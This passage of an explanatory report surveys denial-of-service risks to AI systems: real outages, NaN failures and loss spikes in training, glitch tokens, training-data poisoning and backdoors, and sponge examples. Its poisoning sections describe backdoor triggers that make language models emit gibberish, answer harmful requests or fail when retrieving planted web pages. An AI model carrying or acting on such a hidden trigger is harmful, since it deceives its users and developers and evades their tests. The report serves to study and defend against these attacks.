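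2. The program that builds the feature file asked for the names and types of all columns belonging to a certain table, but its query did not filter by database name. This had been harmless as long as only one database was visible.
3. The query now returned duplicate columns, and the program wrote each one into the file as a feature.
4. The oversized file went out to every machine in the network.
5. To save time, the software on those machines reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the bad file contained more than 200.
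6. The code that checked the limit reported an error. The code that had called it made no provision for an error and stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

The file's only fault was repetition, since every row in it was true. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which does not quite fit its other figures, because twice 60 is only 120. Elsewhere it writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but that number must have more than tripled to pass 200.

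Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so only part of the cluster produced bad files at first. The query ran every five minutes, on either an updated part or an old one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This is unusual for an internal fault, and Cloudflare's staff initially suspected an attack. Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* adds that they also suspected one because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

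Cloudflare gives 11:28 as the time of the first customer errors in its timeline, but 11:20 in its opening paragraph. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded failures from about 11:30. Engineers stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had distributed an earlier, correct file by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, about three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare did not fully restore service until 17:06. Staff had to restart services that the bad file had left in a faulty state, and a backlog of login attempts slowed the company's control panel until about 15:30. During the outage, the tools that add debugging information to errors also slowed the network further by using too much processor time. Checking the number of rows before distributing the file would have prevented the outage.

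Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. With the same file, the new version returned error pages, while the old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. Customers who did not use the score noticed nothing.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 because the new proxy failed visibly. The old proxy gave a score of zero, which has the right type and looks like any other score, so its failure was silent. If every customer had still been using the old proxy, Cloudflare might have learned of the fault only from complaints about blocked visitors.

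But the silent failure did less harm overall. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the impact of the outage by moving two Cloudflare products, Workers KV and Access, to an earlier version of the proxy. That version had the same fault, but with milder consequences. Whether an error or a default value is the better fallback depends on how customers use the model's output.

### Was CrowdStrike's crash a failure of model data?

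On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. As in Cloudflare's outage, the company sent a small file to machines everywhere, the file did not match the program that read it, and the program stopped.

The file contained rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike introduced the mismatch in February and did not notice it because the early rules and the test rules accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the rules sent out in July required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached invalid memory and crashed. It was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole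 computer crashed too. A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but it also assumed 21 inputs.

This is a clear structural mismatch, but no machine learning model read the file. CrowdStrike describes the rules as heuristics "separate and distinct" from the AI on the same computers, and the software applies them by matching text patterns. The company had an obvious interest in saying its AI was not involved, but the technical details support its account.

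ENISA's threat covers Cloudflare's outage but not CrowdStrike's. Without a model, Cloudflare would have had no feature file to distribute, but CrowdStrike's customers would still have had the crash. Cloudflare's model did not itself malfunction, since the new proxy stopped while loading the file. The outage still counts because inconsistent data include data that do not match the software around a model, and the file's only purpose was to list the model's features for that software. The same engineering practices would help against both outages.

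### How one undefined value ruins a training run

Inconsistent data can also stop a model before anybody uses it. Computers represent the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as a special value called "not a number", or NaN. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is itself NaN.

Suppose that the bank's pipeline converts foreign payments into euros by dividing by an exchange rate, and that one faulty record has a zero for both the amount and the rate. The converted amount is NaN. To see what this does, write the toy fraud formula with a weight *w* in place of 0.01:

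*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − *wa*)).

The training program takes a batch of *n* purchases and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that *w* needs:

*g* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a fraudulent purchase and 0 for a legitimate one. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number called the learning rate. If one *a*ᵢ is NaN, so is its term in the sum, and so are *g* and the new *w*. From the next step on, every *p* is NaN, including those for sound purchases. One bad record has destroyed the model in a single step, and a larger batch would not have diluted it.

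Large models usually train with Adam, a method that also keeps running averages of past gradients. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the full equations. Apart from a correction that matters only in the early steps, one of the averages is

*m*ₜ = 0.9*m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*g*ₜ.

A wrong but finite gradient fades from the optimizer's running average, which keeps 0.9 of its previous value at each step. After 50 more steps, the gradient's weight has fallen to about half a per cent of its initial value. A NaN stays in the average indefinitely, because 0.9 times NaN is still NaN. If an engineer restores the model's parameters but not the averages, the parameters will become NaN again at the next step.

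Gradient clipping, a common safety measure, can spread the damage from a bad record to more parameters. It calculates the overall size of the gradient across all parameters and scales every gradient down if that size is too large. A single NaN makes the overall size NaN, and scaling by it turns the other gradients into NaN too, including those of parameters the bad record didn't affect.

If the bank put this model into service, the effect on customers would depend on how the program compares *p* with 0.5. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, a test of whether a NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number is always false. A program that declines a purchase when *p* is greater than 0.5 would therefore approve every purchase, including those made with stolen cards, while one that approves a purchase when *p* is at most 0.5 would decline them all.

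### Loss spikes

Training can also go wrong with ordinary numbers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It normally falls slowly, but in large runs it sometimes jumps, which engineers call a loss spike.

The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022. Molybog and colleagues report that its loss spiked dozens of times, while *COPUS* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 20. Google's engineers restarted training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run, from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data. Those spikes did not return.

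When the engineers later fed the skipped batches to the model, the loss did not spike. Molybog and colleagues infer that the spike came from the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the model, not from the data alone. They argue that Adam can enter a condition in which it takes large steps that are almost unrelated to reducing the loss. In their run with 546 billion parameters, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without any skipping. Their models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no such spikes.

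Some spikes do start with data. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum2 Technical Report*, traced two early spikes in a coding model to sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated 8,192 times. They removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens. They also found that exact duplicates made the loss drop briefly 16 times in each training phase, but this did no measurable harm and they left the duplicates in.

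*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also links spikes to long repetitions, though the same repeated text might cause a spike with the data in one order and not after a reshuffle. The OLMo 2 developers discarded documents in which a short run of tokens repeated 32 times or more, and had the training program ignore any such passages that remained. This made spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

Spikes can also occur without any identified bad data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes that the model's developers could not trace to any particular item and that appeared with several different orderings of the data. *COPUS* describes spikes that occur when engineers increase the batch size partway through training, because Adam's running averages take a few steps to adjust.

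In the most direct test, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that had set off sudden loss spikes and reset Adam's averages, but this only postponed the next spike (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*). Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes but made learning worse.

They also studied slow failures that permanently ruin a run after a long period of normal training, and traced these to rounding errors in the model's last layer. Computing that layer at higher precision prevented the failures for as long as the experiments ran. The results may not carry over fully to the largest runs, because the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and were trained at unusually high learning rates to provoke instability. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind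 spikes in large runs as an open problem.

Current practice reflects these doubts about the data. Developers tend to leave short spikes alone and intervene only when a spike lasts, as *K2-V2* (2025) describes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a procedure that skips the affected update and mixes its data back into later batches at random, which makes sense only if the data are basically sound. If the spike persists, the procedure lowers the learning rate.

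Developers still often roll back training. In the first phase of training the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 375-billion-parameter model, 69 per cent of spike episodes fell in stretches of training that the developers later discarded. The size of the gradient could be used to predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it.

Filtering out degenerate text takes little effort and is worth doing, but a spike during training is weak evidence that somebody has tampered with the data. A spike also takes up the developer's time and computing power, but it does not interrupt a model already in service.

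### Glitch tokens

A language model can fail on formally valid input, usually because developers trained the tokenizer and the model on different text. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's, it gets a token that the model learns almost nothing about, called a glitch token.

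A model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training improves a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the training text. If the token does not occur, its embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the model later receives numbers that carry hardly any information about the token's string.

Land and Bartolo automated the search for glitch tokens. They ranked a model's tokens by how untrained their embeddings looked, then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2 per cent. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. To check this shortcut, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of one open model, OLMo, and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2 per cent. Across the models they examined, glitch tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1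 per cent of the vocabulary.

Reusing another model's tokenizer makes the problem worse. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed glitch tokens among 999 candidates, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text, had 10 among 993.

A single document can create a glitch token. Land and Bartolo traced several StarCoder2 tokens for Swiss German words to one file of word game solutions in the tokenizer data.

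OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many of these strings with something else and could not tell the difference, or repeated themselves endlessly. In GPT-4o, one Chinese character seemed to trigger the marker for the end of a text, which would cut the answer short. This is a nuisance for one person asking one question, but it matters more in a system that processes thousands of documents without supervision, where one such string could break the next program in the chain. These tests date from 2024, and later models may do better. None of the strings that Land and Bartolo tried on Anthropic's Claude 3 models had any effect, although some had affected Claude 2.1.

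Glitch tokens can also indicate training-serving skew. In GPT-2, the token for the carriage return, an invisible character that Windows puts at the end of each line, appears to be untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that the developers cleaned the training text in a way that nobody cleans live input. If so, a user could send the model a character it had never learned just by pasting text from a Windows file.

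## Training data poisoned to make a model unusable

Poisoned training data can make a model useless for everyone, or leave it working normally until a trigger appears in the input. To cause a general failure, an attacker usually has to poison a sizeable share of the training data, because the poisoned examples must outweigh the clean ones. An attacker who wants the model to fail only on a trigger may need very few poisoned examples, and in the largest experiment so far that number hardly changed as the researchers added clean data.

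### The attacker's problem

Suppose that a developer has a set *C* of clean training examples, and that an attacker can add a set *P* of at most *k* poisoned ones. The training program looks for the parameters *θ* with the lowest total loss on everything it receives:

*θ*(*C* ∪ *P*) = the *θ* that minimises Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*), summed over all examples in *C* ∪ *P*.

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the answer recorded for it, and ℓ is the loss on that one example. The attacker wants the resulting model to do as badly as possible on clean test data *T*, and so chooses *P* to

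maximise *L*(*θ*(*C* ∪ *P*), *T*), subject to |*P*| ≤ *k*,

where *L* is the average loss on the test data. An attacker who wants the model to fail only on a trigger has a different aim. If *τ*(*T*) is the same test data with the trigger inserted, the problem becomes

maximise *L*(*θ*(*C* ∪ *P*), *τ*(*T*)), subject to |*P*| ≤ *k* and *L*(*θ*(*C* ∪ *P*), *T*) ≤ *L*(*θ*(*C*), *T*) + *δ*.

When *δ* is small, the added condition keeps the model nearly as good as before on ordinary input, so the developer's usual test results look normal.

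Solving either problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate for *P*. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* studies an older and much smaller type of classifier, and assumes the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. Knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges, but an attacker could use similar data instead, and the assumption gives a worst case. With large language models, researchers usually test one plausible kind of poison. If it fails, a better choice of the same number of examples might still succeed.

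A toy model shows why clean data protect against one kind of failure better than the other. Say that a bank predicts the amount of the next purchase as the average of all past purchases. It has *n* clean records averaging €50, and its checks reject anything above €1,000. An attacker who adds *k* purchases of €1,000 moves the prediction to

(50*n* + 1000*k*) / (*n* + *k*).

The effect of the fake purchases depends on their share of the records rather than their number. With 100 fake purchases, the prediction rises to about €59 if the bank has 10,000 clean records, but only to €50.09 if it has a million.

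Now suppose that the bank keeps a separate average for each shop. To avoid overreacting to a handful of purchases, it starts every shop off with *m* imaginary purchases of €50. For a shop that no real customer uses, the prediction is

(50*m* + 1000*k*) / (*m* + *k*).

The number of clean records, *n*, no longer appears in the formula. If *m* is 100, ten fake purchases give a prediction of about €136 and 250 give about €729, whether the bank has ten thousand other records or ten billion. The unused shop acts as a trigger, so the attacker needs only a fixed number of examples to outweigh the model's default estimate. A neural network differs from a table of averages because different inputs share the same parameters, but with a rare trigger it can behave roughly like the second formula.

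### A spam filter that blocks ordinary mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an early attack of this kind on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from a user's past messages. The attack made the filter useless with access to only 1 per cent of the training messages. An attacker could realistically get that much access, since anyone who knows a person's address can send them mail that may end up in the filter's training data.

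The weakness lies in how such filters learn. They score each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combine the scores. Suppose that a company has 5,000 messages of each kind, and that the word "invoice" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones (2 per cent) and 10 of the spam (0.2 per cent). A simple score for the word is

0.2 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 0.09,

where 0 means legitimate and 1 means spam. If 100 new spam messages contain the word, its frequency in spam rises to 110 in 5,100, or about 2.16 per cent, and the score rises to 0.52. About 1 per cent of the mail has turned good evidence that a message is legitimate into slight evidence that it is spam. If the same happens to enough ordinary words, the filter blocks ordinary mail.

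Unlike the criminals who disputed their own petrol purchases, these attackers don't need false labels. Their messages really are spam, and the filter learns from them as spam, so checking who issued the labels would reveal nothing wrong.

With ten times as many clean messages of each kind, however, the same 100 attack messages would raise the score of "invoice" only to about 0.17.

Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a focused attack, which stops a victim from receiving particular messages. A company could use it to keep a rival's offer from reaching a customer. The customer's other mail would arrive as usual, so the customer might never suspect the filter. This resembles a triggered failure, except that the attacker does not have to get a secret phrase into the message, because the words the rival would naturally use are enough.

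### How damage grows with the poisoned share

For language models, the usual measure of general damage is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity of the text is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

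Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share *ε* of the training tokens was corrupt. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

*Δ* ≈ *Cε*ᵃ,

with an exponent *a* that was not a whole number.

This is odd, because the simplest theory predicts *a* = 2. In that theory, the clean model sits at a smooth minimum of the loss, and a small share of poison *ε* moves its parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*. The loss is flat at the minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth problems of this kind generally give an exponent of 2, so something in real training must break the assumption of a smooth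 minimum.

They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. Such examples carry a lot of information, but a training method that gives them full weight also gives more weight to extreme poison. In a regression model that they can solve exactly, the best compromise between these effects makes the damage scale as a fractional power of the poisoned share. The exponent depends on *q*, which is larger when extreme examples are rarer. It is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would divide the damage by about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

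The link from this regression to language models depends on what the paper calls a modelling hypothesis. The measured exponent also changed during training and with the size of the model, so results from a small model may not predict the damage to a larger one. The experiments used random corruption, so a carefully designed attack could do more harm. But for any positive exponent, the damage disappears as the poisoned share approaches zero. An attacker with a fixed number of documents therefore does less general damage as the developer adds clean data.

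### 250 documents

A triggered failure behaved quite differently in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "few hundred" poisoned documents that Nolan reported. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch to see whether larger ones need more poisoned documents.

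The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated to make the best use of a given computing budget. For the largest model, this came to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that ratio, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, and repeated every run three times with different random starting conditions.

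Each poisoned document began with ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team wanted a model that wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Many other backdoors show up reliably only after further training.

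To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, both with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since it meant that the text had visibly deteriorated.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack therefore still worked when the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large.

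The number 250 has no special significance, since the team tested only three values. Anthropic's graphs of the models' progress show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. A run with 150 might well have succeeded in the larger models.

Earlier research expressed the amount of data an attacker controls as a percentage of the training set. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this gibberish attack in 2024, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents are enough, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put them without adding work, whereas a defender who relied on the percentage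 might conclude that size protects the largest models.

### Why the number mattered and the share did not

Another possible explanation for the result of the main comparison is that two effects roughly cancelled out. The larger models saw more clean data, which could have weakened the attack, but larger models also learn more from each example, which could have strengthened it.

The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out because they change the amount of clean data but not the model. In both model sizes tested, gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. That amount varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with twentyfold in the main comparison.

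Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments with other behaviours. In the first, they continued training a half-trained open model, Pythia, which has 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples in which a trigger made English text switch to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, giving the finished model extra training on a smaller data set, so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack.

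When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The model's parameters are adjusted once per batch, and the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, though they haven't tested this directly.

The toy bank suggests why clean data gave so little protection. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them provides no direct signal to change what the model has learned about that phrase. In this respect, it is easy to teach a model to respond to a rare phrase with gibberish. The same lack of examples leaves glitch tokens untrained.

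Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a more formal account. They analyse how the trigger strength needed to backdoor a single artificial neuron, meaning how much the trigger must change the input, depends on the poisoned share of the training data, *π*. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the input, the required strength grows as *π*^(−1/2). If it can learn a feature, training pushes that feature towards the trigger, and the required strength grows only as *π*^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 would therefore require a trigger 10 times as strong with a learned feature, compared with 100 times as strong with fixed features. Tests on small image collections showed the same advantage for networks that learn features.

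This makes the language model results less surprising but does not fully explain them. In the theory, an attacker who poisons a smaller share of the data still has to compensate somehow, whereas Souly and colleagues left the trigger unchanged. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it describes poisoned data only as a share of the total and can't predict a number of documents.

Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written in response to requests that mentioned other names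 or no name, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The researchers suggest that poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so a model cannot learn from them alone which of the two goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger would help it link the behaviour to the trigger. A simple image classifier showed a similar effect. With 500 poisoned pictures, a white patch made it misread 9.8 per cent of certain digits, and this rose to 60.5 per cent when the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect, and the attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

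None of these behaviours is a denial of service, but the results suggest that a company could test a suspicious data set by fine-tuning on it alone, see nothing unusual, and then create the backdoor it was testing for by mixing the set with clean data.

### How far the result carries over

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, to models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are much bigger. Later work mostly tests other behaviours instead of repeating this experiment. It supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies enormously.

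Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. They too found that the number of poisoned examples determined success, but no attack worked with fewer than 750. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a harder behaviour, an unauthorised action by a software agent. They failed with 250 poisoned documents in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though they trained each model only once.

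*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests backdoors that respond only when several separate strings all appear in the input. With nine strings, some models had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples, and with ten, most had not. An attacker who uses a complex trigger so that nobody sets it off by accident may therefore have to supply more poisoned data.

*Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English and French language models trained to switch language when they encounter planted phrases. The phrases worked more than 98 per cent of the time in the versions with 8 and 24 billion parameters. This extends the evidence beyond 13 billion parameters, but *Gaperon* used 25,600 examples for each phrase and did not look for the minimum, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 250.

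A successful backdoor can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the Pythia models on clean data alone, the language switch slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, and they found no simple rule. Clean data had offered little protection in the main experiment, but there the training data included poisoned documents until the end.

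After pretraining, chatbot developers train their models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hardly any customer uses a model without this further training, so it matters whether a backdoor survives it. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their own pretraining attacks did not. They consider the question open, noting that both teams used fairly small models and a simple form of further training.

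The researchers also placed the 250 documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish text that gets through the crawling and filtering traced in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. If one page in 20 got through, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 pages on the web to get 250 into the data.

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The first point is persuasive, but the second may be too simple. A model might learn less from one long page than from many separate documents, for the same reason that densely packed batches worked less well.

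Finally, the trigger has to reach the model. A person who types it into a chatbot gets gibberish and harms nobody else. In a more worrying example from Anthropic, an attacker puts the phrase on certain websites so that models become unusable whenever they retrieve pages from them. If an attacker posted the phrase in a company's customer reviews, for instance, the company might no longer be able to use AI systems to read its own site. The model would still work everywhere else, so a developer who tested it on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

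### Fine-tuning a model that does not stop

A model can also become unusable by writing too much. Language models produce answers one token at a time and learn from examples when to stop. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* that poisoned fine-tuning data can undermine their ability to stop.

"Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models" (Gao et al., 2024) describes an attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and cost less than a dollar. A single poisoned example made the models repeat themselves up to the maximum length of about 16,000 tokens, where they had previously stopped after about 500. A server that could finish 64 normal answers a minute would finish only 2 of these, and other customers would have to wait.

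One example is far fewer than 250 documents, but the situations differ. Fine-tuning sets are small, and the model is trained on them last, so little or no clean training follows to weaken the effect. The attacker also needs different access. OpenAI's customers fine-tune private versions of a model, so a customer who deliberately poisoned one would mainly harm their own service. A more plausible victim is a company that fine-tunes on unchecked examples from a supplier or from users.

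A limit on answer length would protect the server, but it would not make the repetitive answers more useful. If the model overran on ordinary questions, a short test before release would show the fault, so the company could detect it more easily than a hidden gibberish trigger. The test would probably miss a model that overran only on a trigger.

### Sponge poisoning

Some attacks leave a model's answers almost intact but increase the energy and time needed to produce each one. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. An ordinary sponge example increases energy use and processing time for a single input, while sponge poisoning increases them for every input, including those from honest users.

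The attack exploits a shortcut in some specialised chips, which skip multiplications by zero because the result is always zero. This saves work because a large share of the intermediate values in many neural networks are zero. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 values and 600 are zero, so the chip processes only 400. If an attacker trains the network so that only 100 are zero, the chip has to process 900, or 2.25 times as many, even if the final answers stay the same. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could cancel almost all of the benefit of such chips.

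This also limits the damage. Once there are no zeros left to skip, the model uses as much time and energy as it would on a chip without the shortcut, and the attack cannot increase either further. A company whose hardware never skips zeros would lose little. A company that bought just enough zero-skipping chips for its normal traffic might no longer be able to answer requests in time, and a battery-powered device would run down sooner.

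Despite its name, sponge poisoning mainly involves tampering with the training process rather than the data. The attacker rewards the network for producing fewer zeros while it learns from ordinary examples. Cinà and colleagues showed that controlling only some of the training updates is enough. An outside contractor hired to train a model could have that control, as could a participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data.

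*The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) relies even less on training data. It changes a trained model's parameters directly and needs only a few data samples to guide the changes.

A customer could verify every training example and still receive a model altered in this way. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, since the attacker tries to preserve accuracy. The customer would have to measure the model's energy use and running time on the intended hardware and compare them with those of a model from a trusted source.

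## Inputs and retrieved documents that stall or block a model

Some inputs take a model far longer to process than others, even if nobody has tampered with the model. An attacker with no access to the training data may therefore be able to stall the model with a single question, or with a web page that it retrieves while answering another user's question. A planted page can also make the model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered, which makes the service useless to that user without slowing it down.

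### Why some answers cost more than others

A language model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole input in one pass, then writes the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. As Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *ThinkTrap* (2025), the cost of the first stage grows with the length of the input, and the cost of the second grows roughly with the length of the output. A simple estimate of the total time is

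*T* ≈ *αn* + *βm*,

where *n* is the number of tokens read and *m* the number written. *β* is much larger than *α*, because the hardware can process input tokens side by side but has to finish each output token before it starts the next.

Suppose *α* is 0.1 milliseconds and *β* is 20 milliseconds (both figures are invented). A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 250 of output takes 5.1 seconds. Lengthening the input to 20,000 tokens raises this only to 7 seconds, but lengthening the output to 5,000 tokens raises it to about 100 seconds, roughly 20 times the original. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the square of the length, so it is too low for very long texts.

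Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps count towards *m* even if the user never sees them, so a model may generate 5,000 tokens to give a two-word answer.

Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine, can require further computation. For example, if an agent starts with 1,000 tokens, calls ten tools that each return 2,000 more, and rereads everything after each call, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 3,000, and so on up to 21,000, for a total of 121,000. Servers can avoid most of this rereading by storing intermediate results, but these take up memory.

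### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of attacking a model by increasing its resource use. They searched automatically for short texts that made language models use as much energy as possible, and compared them with ordinary text and random characters of the same length. This table gives some of their measurements on a graphics processor, as multiples of the figure for ordinary text.

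| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| Translating English into French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translating English into German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |

Much of the increase comes from the tokenizer, which gives common words a single token but breaks unfamiliar strings into many. In the researchers' example, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, and one typo raises the count to 7. Most of the rest comes from longer output, which is why translation is so vulnerable.

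The figures for random text matter even to a company that nobody is attacking, because a file garbled by a faulty conversion may take several times as much computation to process as the original.

Sponge examples affected image classifiers much less. The most effective ones for ResNet-18 raised its energy use by only about 3 per cent compared with ordinary pictures. Such a classifier performs the same operations on every picture, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros that specialised chips skip.

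The researchers also tested a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing its internal workings. They found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text. This factor of 6,000 should be treated with some caution, since the increases on the researchers' own machines were by factors in the tens. They suspected that Azure reused stored translations. If it answered some of the ordinary requests that way, the comparison exaggerates how much harder the sponge examples were to translate. Even so, six seconds is a long time for 50 characters, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers informed Microsoft, and together they had sponge examples added to MITRE's catalogue of attacks.

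### Reasoning that goes on too long

Some of the techniques from 2020 are now much less effective. Li and colleagues note that packing many tokens into a short text worked on a type of translation model whose design most chatbots don't share, and that modern tokenizers have made models more tolerant of misspellings. But current models can write much longer outputs than early ones, and newer attacks exploit this.

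Reasoning models sometimes waste computation even when no one is attacking them. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. Missing information can make this worse. For example, a customer might ask the bank's chatbot whether she could still afford a loan if her rent rose as much as last year, but not give the rent. The chatbot ought to ask for it, but a reasoning model may instead try one assumption after another. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites research in which missing premises prolonged reasoning without benefit, and other research in which longer reasoning made answers less accurate. A missing field can therefore act like a sponge example, and in such cases ENISA's two causes of denial of service, inconsistent data and sponge examples, are hard to tell apart.

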